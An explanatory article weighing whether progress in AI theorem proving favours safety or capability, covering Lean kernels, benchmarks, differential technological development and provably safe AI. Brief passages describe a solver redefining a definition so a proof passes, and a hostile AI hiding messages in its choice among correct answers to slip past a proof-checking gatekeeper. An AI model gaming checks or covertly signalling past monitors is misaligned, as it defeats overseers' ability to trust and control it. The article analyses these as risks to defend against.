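# Does progress in AI theorem proving favour safety or capability?

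## What AI theorem proving is

AI theorem proving is the use of artificial intelligence to find proofs of precisely stated claims. A claim may concern mathematics, for instance that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or a computer program, for instance that it never opens a file without the owner's permission. Computer scientists have tried to automate proof since the 1950s. In the 2020s, large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) began to write proofs in languages that allow a computer to check them. By late 2026 Claude had written a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

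People who work on the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether progress in AI theorem proving is good news. Some expect software, including software that AI systems write, to become trustworthy as proofs get easier to produce. Others think the main result will be AI systems that reason better in general and help to build their own successors.

### Proof assistants and kernels

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language and a machine checks them. Much of the current AI work uses Lean. The simplest example in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* fits on one line:

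```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

The word `theorem` introduces a claim, and `one_plus_one` is its name. The claim is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. The proof here is just `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which makes Lean compute both sides and compare them. If the 2 were changed to a 3, Lean would report an error because the two sides would not be equal.

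Most proofs need more than computation. Their writers use tactics, which are commands that turn a goal into simpler goals. For example, a claim about every natural number can often be proved by induction, which splits it into two goals. The first is to prove the claim for zero, and the second is to prove that whenever it holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1. These two finite proofs cover infinitely many cases, which testing could not do.

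The kernel is the small, trusted part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. Lean's developers describe their kernel as minimal and say it only checks proof terms, the low-level objects that tactics produce. A tactic must give the kernel a complete term to check, so a bug in a tactic can waste the user's time but cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted.

### Finding a proof and checking one

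Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and there are 100 plausible moves at each step. A blind search faces 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences, while a checker that receives one finished sequence has to check only 20 steps. AI is used to guide the search so that far fewer sequences need to be tried. The check does not depend on how the proof was found, so if the checker is sound, a proof it accepts can be trusted even when the program that found it is huge, opaque or hostile.

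This division of labour is older than language models. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, a paper on proof in security, describes an untrusted software supplier who must send a proof that the code is safe to run. The recipient checks the proof with a program small and simple enough to inspect. Theorem provers are often "large and ugly", which the paper attributes to results of Gödel and Turing that imply no prover of bounded size is general enough. The arrangement suits language models, which are about as large and hard to inspect as a prover can get, because the recipient only has to inspect the checker.

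An accepted proof certifies only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms behind it. The Lean developers' guide to validating proofs distinguishes a proof's validity from the meaning of its statement, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for missing proofs, so a theorem can look complete while a lemma it depends on is unproved. A command that lists the axioms in use exposes this. Changing a definition is a subtler way to mislead. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of a problem about the greatest element of a set. If the solver redefines "is greatest" to mean only "is a member", the theorem reads the same but is far easier to prove. A tool named comparator guards against such tricks. Someone writes the intended statement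 in a trusted file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves that statement before replaying it in the kernel.

Kernels can fail too. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry` but was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a false statement, and the Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to their account as excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug worked even against comparator, according to the release note from Lean (2026). Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated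 flaw in nanoda. Six days before that fix, Lean (2026) had repaired a less serious kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can fix such bugs quickly in a small program, but AI systems are now good enough to help find them, and a machine-checked proof is only as reliable as the checkers used to verify it.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification is theorem proving applied to programs. It means proving that a system satisfies its specification, which is a formula in a chosen logic that states what the system must or must not do. For example, the specification of a program that sorts lists might require that, for every input list, the output is in increasing order and contains exactly the same items. A proof would establish this for all lists, while testing checks only the lists that someone tries.

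Such a proof closes the spec-implementation gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what the program does. It leaves open the world-spec gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what people need. Suppose the author of the sorting specification requires increasing order but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list then satisfies the specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. Somebody will notice this mistake in a sorting program. A rule about who may read a patient's records is harder to specify correctly, and a requirement that an AI system do no harm is harder still. The kernel can't detect mistakes in either specification, because it has no access to what the author meant.

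Engineers already verify working systems in this way. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, gives two examples in the magazine Asterisk. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its system for deciding who may access what. seL4, an operating-system kernel, has proofs of its key properties in Isabelle.

### Formal and informal mathematics

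Informal mathematics is ordinary mathematics, written in everyday language and notation. Human readers or other models have to judge whether it is correct, which is slow, and they can miss errors. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took him about a year to get round. Formal mathematics is written in a formal language so that a kernel can check it. Writing a formal proof takes more work because it must include the obvious steps that a proof for human readers skips. It also can't rely on centuries of published work, only on the small part of mathematics that somebody has already formalized.

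Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal statements or proofs into a formal language, and it could remove most of that labour. Mistakes in a translated proof are fairly harmless, because the kernel rejects the result. A mistranslated statement is worse, because the kernel may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This is a small-scale case of the world-spec gap. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems formalize advanced mathematics, experts of at least PhD level therefore wrote all the formal statements, other experts reviewed them, and the AI systems were left to produce only the proofs.

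### The checker's verdict as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using numerical rewards to make better-rewarded actions more likely. In most fields the reward is hard to produce, since grading an essay takes a person, or a second model that the first may learn to fool. In formal mathematics the checker can supply it automatically and in any quantity. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes this process in a small open system. The program draws a theorem from a collection, reads the list of goals still to prove and proposes a tactic. Lean applies the tactic and returns any remaining goals, or an error. Once every branch is complete, the prover receives a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the finished proof tree, so a proof three levels deep earns a higher reward (−3) than one ten levels deep (−10). The system stores successful proofs for further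 training, and favours theorems at the edge of its current ability. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024, uses much the same method with over ten thousand times the computing power.

Marblestone notes that in this kind of training, when the translator garbles a theorem and the prover proves the garbled version, the proof is still a valid example of reasoning that the model can learn from. Such an error would ruin a safety guarantee but does little harm to training. In this respect at least, proof technology is easier to use for making models more capable than for making systems trustworthy.

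Feedback from the checker also matters after training. Arnal and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 72 problems and let it run its attempts through Lean as often as its budget allowed. It solved 43 or 44 of them in each of three runs. When they took away the tools for running Lean and left everything else in place, it solved 4.

### AI mathematics in late 2026

Scores have recently risen most steeply on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. It measures informal ability, since systems submit an answer without a formal proof. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%. OpenAI's own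 figure for GPT-6 Astra is 97.6%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. Epoch declared the tier saturated in September 2026, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

Those percentages come from different versions of FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark as a whole. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. That access does not seem to explain the rise in scores, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 55% on the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% on those it had.

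AI systems have also reached or neared the maximum score on formal benchmarks. PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for undergraduates, written in Lean. Lwin's system, which wraps Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in extra tools and checks, proved all of them at an average cost of $4.72 each, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several other systems with full marks at the end of September. Lwin also ran the system on only 100 of the 500 tasks in a software-verification benchmark, covering such things as compilers and type systems. It solved all 100 with several different models. Under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use, the best configuration solved 96.

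AutoformBench is harder because its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources and the solver has to build many of the missing definitions and lemmas. GPT-6 Astra proved 281 tasks with a spending limit of $200 per task, and none of the nine models that Arnal and colleagues tried could prove 59 of the tasks.

According to Anthropic, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the largest anyone has constructed in Lean. The company reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and that the only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to tackle next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that the finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a multi-year project to formalize the same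 theorem, compiled the code himself, ran comparator and wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, that the proof checks out. Compiling it on a 96-core machine took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's entire mathematics library, but nobody had to read the 13 million lines. Buzzard thinks the result tells mathematicians essentially nothing about Fermat, since they already trusted the theorem, but he was impressed that a machine could formalize thousands of pages of literature end to end.

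*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested whether AI systems could prove or disprove 68 unsolved problems in Lean on a budget of $300 each. The problems are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were chosen for interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, which is low compared with scores on the other benchmarks, but no human had solved these problems either. In Epoch AI's announcement, Bloom roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. Mathematicians have nonetheless adopted the tools quickly. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single unreleased model.

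Few of these results came from systems built only to prove theorems. Anthropic describes the model behind the Fermat proof as a general-purpose research model, and Lwin's provers are ordinary coding agents with access to Lean. A laboratory that improves these systems makes them better at both verifying software and writing it. The question is whether this progress does more to help people verify systems or to make systems more capable.

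## What it means for progress to favour safety

In 2021, a user of LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI risk, asked nearly the same question in a post titled *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* The founding of the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics, under the logician Jeremy Avigad, prompted the post. One of the centre's stated goals was to make mathematics more legible to outsiders as well as mathematicians. Since mathematics already helps engineers understand their software and machines, the user hoped that better automated proving might also help people understand what motivates an AI system.

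The author worried that nobody can put bounds on the problems superhuman mathematical reasoning could solve, which might include planning and acting in the real world in pursuit of a goal. Language models of the time had little memory and mostly reacted to their immediate input. The author argued that a mathematical result stores a thought very precisely, and later results build on it. A model that learned to predict what follows from a set of assumptions might therefore learn to develop a line of thought over time, which models had learned only poorly from rambling everyday text.

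The only direct answer on the page was "Unlikely", with a link. The author had remarked that a definite yes would be a first, since no other technical field had struck them as definitely beneficial. That standard is very demanding, and people who set research priorities usually apply a comparative one.

### Differential technological development

The comparative standard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and no ban is completely effective. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He proposed differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other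 technologies less hazardous. In biology, for instance, vaccines and sensors should come early and biological weapons as late as possible. In his scheme, a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless the country behind it is responsible.

By this standard, theorem proving can favour safety even if it does some harm. The test is its differential safety value, which is the safety benefit of advancing it minus the harm from the dangerous capabilities it brings forward.

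Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for governments and funders. Their model case is climate policy, where low-emission technologies have advanced ahead of dirtier ones. The approach works only if someone can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps both requirements.

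In *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, the same researchers list four kinds of technology. Theorem proving has uses that fit every one of them:

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example from theorem proving |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Automatic rewards for training more capable general reasoners |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to prevent harm | Proofs about the code of an AI system |
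| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | Verified software that withstands attacks by AI systems |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits at less risk | A narrow system that returns only checked proofs, in place of a general agent |

A funder who pays for a better prover advances all of these uses together, and has little say over the proportions.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that the category is defined well enough to guide such decisions. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make an American first strike more likely because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies especially worth promoting included superintelligence, on the grounds that it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology.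 Nielsen suspects that few people would now put work on superintelligence in that category. He suggests this may be because many people in 2002 worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, while today many worry about AI and few about nanotechnology.

### Four questions that people run together

Somebody who says that theorem proving is "good for safety" may be answering any of these questions:

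- Is it useful for safety?
- Is it more useful for safety than for capability?
- Would it arrive anyway?
- Does the order of arrival matter?

Usefulness is the easiest to show. Amazon's proofs about Cedar and the proofs about seL4 are both useful. But plenty of things are useful for safety, including faster computers, and nobody concludes that safety funders should pay for those. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, broadly favours using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

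Whether theorem proving helps safety more than capability is much harder to establish, because the same advance contributes to both. A list of safety applications, however long, can't settle this without an estimate of the capability gains. The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues more generally that speeding up the capabilities most useful for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should not be a priority at present.

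A common reply is that AI companies will build strong provers whatever anyone else does. Bostrom discussed a general version of this reply in *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes at length. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argued that steering research is not futile even so, because it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also noticed that scientists rarely use the argument against an increase in their own funding, although it equally implies that the extra money would be wasted on work that will get done anyway.

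It is also hard to predict what would happen without a funder's help. In the discussion under *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one forecaster settled on a chance of under 8% that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. A funder who relied on that forecast would have overestimated how much difference a grant could make, because the companies reached that level without one.

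The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them are certain to arrive. Bostrom's example was nanotechnology, where defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack. The corresponding hope for theorem proving is that verified software will be widely used before AI systems can break into almost all other software. Some people expect theorem proving to advance faster than the automation of AI research, which would leave time to use the proofs. Order also matters within theorem proving. If strong provers arrive years before anyone has written the specifications they need, most of the safety benefit will be delayed, but the provers can help train better reasoning models immediately.

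### An illustrative model

A small formula keeps these questions apart. It is an illustration, it comes from no published source, and the numbers below are not estimates of anything:

```
D = kΔ[σs − (τ + ρ)c]
```

D is the differential safety value of a piece of work, such as a grant for a better prover. The other symbols are:

- Δ, the months of proving progress gained;
- k, the counterfactual share, meaning the part of that progress that would not have happened without the funder;
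- s, the safety benefit of one month of proving progress if people had every specification they needed;
- σ, the share of that benefit they can reach with the specifications that exist;
- τ, the transfer to general capability, in months of general AI progress per month of proving progress;
- ρ, the further months of general progress that come from faster AI research;
- c, the harm done when general capability arrives one month sooner.

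Suppose a grant brings six months of proving progress and a fifth of it would not have happened otherwise, so Δ = 6 and k = 0.2. Let s = 1, which fixes the unit of benefit, and let c = 2, so that a month of faster general capability does twice as much harm as a month of fully usable proving progress does good. Suppose also that existing specifications give access to 30% of the benefit, so σ = 0.3.

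If τ + ρ = 0.1, each month of proving progress brings general capability forward by a tenth of a month, or about three days. The bracket is then 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, and D = 0.2 × 6 × 0.1 = +0.12. If τ + ρ = 0.2, or about six days, the bracket is 0.3 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1, and D = −0.12. D is zero when τ + ρ = σs/c = 0.15. The grant helps in the first case and harms in the second, but the cases differ by only about three days per month, a difference nobody can currently measure.

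The next table varies the counterfactual share:

| τ + ρ | D if k = 0.02 | D if k = 0.2 | D if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.012 | +0.12 | +0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.012 | −0.12 | −0.60 |

So k changes the size of the effect but not its sign. If the progress would happen anyway, there is equally good reason to think that a grant for provers does little harm and that it does little good. People who use this argument to excuse the risks of their work should discount its benefits by the same factor.

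Better specifications, unlike better provers, make any proving progress more valuable, whoever paid for it. Suppose all six months of progress would happen without any grant. A grant for provers then achieves nothing, since k = 0, but a grant for specifications that raises σ from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 to the safety benefit. Even if other people would have written four-fifths of those specifications anyway, the grant contributes 0.12, as much as in the favourable case for provers. That contribution is still positive when τ + ρ is 0.2, provided that writing specifications does not speed up general capability. The formula leaves out the cost of raising σ by that much, which may be high.

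The formula also makes the worry from 2021 precise. That worry didn't require believing that mathematical reasoning would probably lead to dangerous general capability, only that nobody could rule it out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that τ + ρ is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 1, so that every month of proving progress brings a whole month of general progress. The average is 0.19, and the unlikely large transfer contributes more to it than the likely small one. With the other numbers unchanged, D comes to about −0.10. Unexpected safety benefits would push D in the other direction, so the worry is a reason to look for evidence about transfer but doesn't settle whether proving progress favours safety.

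### What the model leaves out

The formula applies the same k to the safety benefit and the effect on capability, but the two shares could differ. AI companies already train their models on mathematics for commercial reasons, while fewer people may be ready to verify a hospital's software. Suppose a grant accounts for 20% of the safety benefit but only 5% of the effect on capability. Then even with τ + ρ = 0.2, the total is 6 × (0.2 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 0.4) = +0.24. So the counterfactual share can change the sign after all, if it differs between the two uses. This is probably the best argument for a funder who wants to back provers despite expecting a lot of transfer.

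The model also assumes that c is positive, meaning faster general capability does harm. The funder Open Philanthropy, in *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, tested that assumption with figures from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Spread evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 a year. If safe advanced AI would end those other risks, getting it a year earlier would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.16 points.

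The lost year of preparation counts against this. If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 points to 2.5, each lost year adds 0.125 points to the risk and faster AI is slightly beneficial. If ten years of research would be enough, each lost year adds 0.25 points and faster AI is harmful. Open Philanthropy concluded that the net effect was unclear and said it had little confidence in the conference's figures. If c is negative, as Bostrom's 2002 remarks on superintelligence imply, transfer counts as a benefit.

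The formula gives every month the same weight, although some months may matter far more than others. The 2022 LessWrong post *A note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that a piece of research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capability. It supposes that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across the board, takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those years in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, the four problems can be finished with a year to spare. Work that brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, which is too few to finish them, no matter how much parallel research the same work produces. The first year of speed-up therefore does no harm,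 while the second makes it impossible to finish alignment in time, so no constant c can represent the harm.

The benefit may also have thresholds. If an attacker needs only one way in, verifying half the programs on a server may bring much less than half the benefit of verifying all of them.

This account also leaves out dates. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* put more weight on the length of the final period before strong superintelligence than on AGI's overall arrival date. This period starts when people understand roughly how AGI will work, and the commenter guessed that each doubling of it could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. On that view, progress in theorem proving would do limited harm by slightly hastening the start of the period but much more by speeding up AI research during it, so ρ would deserve more weight than τ.

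The formula also leaves out who uses a prover. A verified operating system protects a criminal's computer as well as a hospital's, and a company with a large lead may use a new capability differently from one struggling to catch up.

With this many unmeasured quantities, people can easily choose numbers that give the answer they want. A comment on the 2022 note warns that such reasoning can support any conclusion, and that people will want to conclude that their own work is good on balance. Nielsen recommends regular, independent evaluations from diverse sources. Theorem proving is overdue for such an evaluation because τ depends on how a prover works. A specialised program that can only propose tactics in Lean has little to transfer to other tasks, but the strongest provers of 2026 are general-purpose models.

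## The argument for provably safe AI and its critics

The largest safety benefit that anyone has claimed for theorem proving is control over AI systems more intelligent than people. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, think proof is the only way to get it. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) starts from the observation that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. If people let an AI system act only after it has supplied a proof that the action is safe, they don't have to trust the system or understand how it works. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right, the safety benefit (s in the formula above) could outweigh a lot of transfer.

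### Proof-carrying code and guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal extends proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which each program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. They would pair it with hardware that runs only programs with such a proof, so that AI chips, drones and DNA synthesizers all check a proof before they act. An AI system could write the program and its proof, but not the checker.

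They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. Under their scheme, the design program would release a design only with a proof that it was safe for humans. The chips would not run an uncertified program, the DNA synthesizer would not start, and the drones would not take off.

Few of the deployed programs would be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy inside to verify. Developers would use neural networks to discover algorithms and then have AI systems rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect little loss of performance, because they think neural networks are better than other software at learning but have no special advantage once trained.

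They call this the only path to controllable AI because of Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer from this, and from the fact that computers have finitely many states, that a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a powerful enough AI system may find. The inference is correct for a machine that the axioms describe completely. If the axioms describe it only partly, a safe machine may have no proof of safety because the axioms allow something that physics forbids. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. So an engineer who can't find a proof has no guarantee that the system is safe, but also no evidence from this alone that a violation exists.

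A year later Tegmark and Omohundro were among the 17 authors of a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee rests on three parts, and for each part they rank the options by how much safety they would give if they worked:

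| Part | What it provides | Bottom of the ranking | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen as a result of the AI system's output | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | No model needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable | No specification | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context |
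| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of traffic and collision rules, and the world model would cover the car's parts, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the model to be imperfect and show how its errors weaken a proof's guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system stays safe. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

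The two papers differ in detail, but the strong case for provable safety needs roughly the same four premises in both:

1. AI systems can find proofs that people could not find or could not afford to write.
2. People can check a proof without trusting the system that found it.
3. People can model the relevant systems and their surroundings well enough, and specify what counts as safe.
4. Governments or industry bodies can make developers deploy only what comes with a proof.

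If all four are true, people could safely put even a hostile AI system to work.

### Finding proofs and checking them

The claim about finding proofs looked speculative in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro's best evidence was a system from Meta that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics. They admitted that AI did not yet have all the abilities they needed, but expected language models to help by splitting proofs into parts. If each step of a proof is a choice between two moves, a blind search for a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰ possible sequences to check, about a trillion. Guessing the right halfway point reduces this to two searches of 2²⁰ sequences each, about two million in total.

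Progress since then has largely supported them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems writing a program together with a proof that it is correct succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Lwin's software proofs and the Fermat proof went further in 2026. AI systems still solve few of the open Erdős problems, but Omohundro thinks today's graduate students could do the mathematics his proposal needs. If so, it mostly requires long proofs rather than brilliant ones.

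Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training an expert prover only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact with nothing but a proof checker. Such a system would know little about the outside world and could hardly seek power in it. But the strongest provers of 2026 are general-purpose models, so the proofs come from the kind of system they are supposed to contain. Those proofs can still be trustworthy, but building such a system advances general AI capabilities in a way that building an isolated prover might not have.

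The argument's strongest premise is that proofs are easy to check. Metamath's proof verifier is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The Lean kernel bugs of July 2026 showed that a small checker can still be wrong, but people can inspect a small program, repair it and compare its results with those of independently written checkers. They also have to trust the hardware it runs on, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

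Even a correct answer can be dangerous, because a hostile AI system could hide a message in its choice among correct answers. If 1,024 (2¹⁰) answers satisfy the specification, the choice of one can convey ten bits of information. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes requiring a second proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on the post pointed out that the time or energy the system takes to answer could carry information too. The uniqueness requirement is also hard to meet for software, since countless programs can satisfy the same specification. Ammann allows a weaker version that only limits how much information the choice can carry.

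### Verifying the neural network itself

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers it hopeless to try to prove an AI system safe by proving something about its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and wrote much of a PhD on related questions. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The tools also can't simplify the task by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, because a proof about exact numbers would miss rounding errors. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives slightly different results depending on which pair the computer adds first.

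Jason Gross and co-authors made one of the most serious attempts at such proofs in 2024. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a short list, and then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. Four numbers with 64 possible values each make 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. A compact proof uses an understanding of how the network works to cover many lists at once. For instance, if one part of the network always gives more weight to larger numbers, the proof can bound the effect of all the smaller ones together. Each such bound is a little loose, and the looseness accumulates, so the shorter proofs tended to guarantee lower accuracy.

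The computation needed to check their best compact proofs grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each item in its input. Under a cubic law, a network 100 times as wide takes a million times as much computation to verify but only about 10,000 times as much to run, because the computation for running it grows roughly with the square of the width. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, therefore reads the paper as close to a negative result. He saw it as the last good chance to verify neural networks directly in the time available, and it had achieved barely better than cubic scaling on a toy problem. A better prover could take over the human work of devising such proofs, but checking them would not take much less computation unless the prover also found much more compact ones.

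The advocates mostly agree with this objection, so it weakens their case less than it first seems to. Ammann largely accepts that weights are intractable and wants guarantees about a system's outputs, judged in a separate world model. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro describes a gatekeeper between a complicated AI system and the world. The system can run any computation, but the gatekeeper lets a solution through only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

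A gatekeeper needs something precise to check, such as a program or a schedule for a power grid. Nobody can prove that a chatbot's advice about a divorce is harmless. The alternative is to turn a network's knowledge into ordinary code, but the ability to do this may come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI system may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can put all of its own knowledge into code, though they hope that other AI systems could extract the knowledge by examining the network from outside. By 2025 Tegmark was conjecturing that the extractable share would grow as networks become more intelligent. If he is right, this route would become easier when people need it most.

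### Models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs are about symbols, so they can only guarantee something about an approximation of the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but the proof did not cover the descent itself, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, eliminating every software fault would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

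A model also needs data on the initial state of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone could measure a human body in enough detail. Scientists at Google took years to map one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A sound model allows for everything that can really happen, and perhaps for things that can't. Suppose a model of a cooling system establishes only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That is enough to prove the equipment safe if it can tolerate 60 degrees, but not if it can tolerate only 45, even if the real temperature never passes 30. The model has to be broad enough to be sound and precise enough to permit useful actions.

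Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe anyone can achieve both in the cases that matter. He attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and turned down co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. One of Ammann's examples supports Hatfield-Dodds's view more than it supports the agenda. Google DeepMind trained a robot to play table tennis in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how inaccurate the springs can be, so the simulation can't support a guarantee even though it is accurate enough to train a robot that wins matches.

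Some of the disagreement is about what the advocates promise. Dickson thinks they promise failure rates of zero. But Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment on Dickson's article that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows specifications that include probabilities of harm. Dickson's reading fits the 2023 paper better, since it discusses making bad outcomes provably impossible.

Even a modest guarantee depends on the world model behind it, so Hatfield-Dodds says that people who doubted an AI system was safe will instead doubt that the model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and asking whether each is serious. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage because other people can criticise an explicit assumption, but it does not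 make the assumption more likely to be true.

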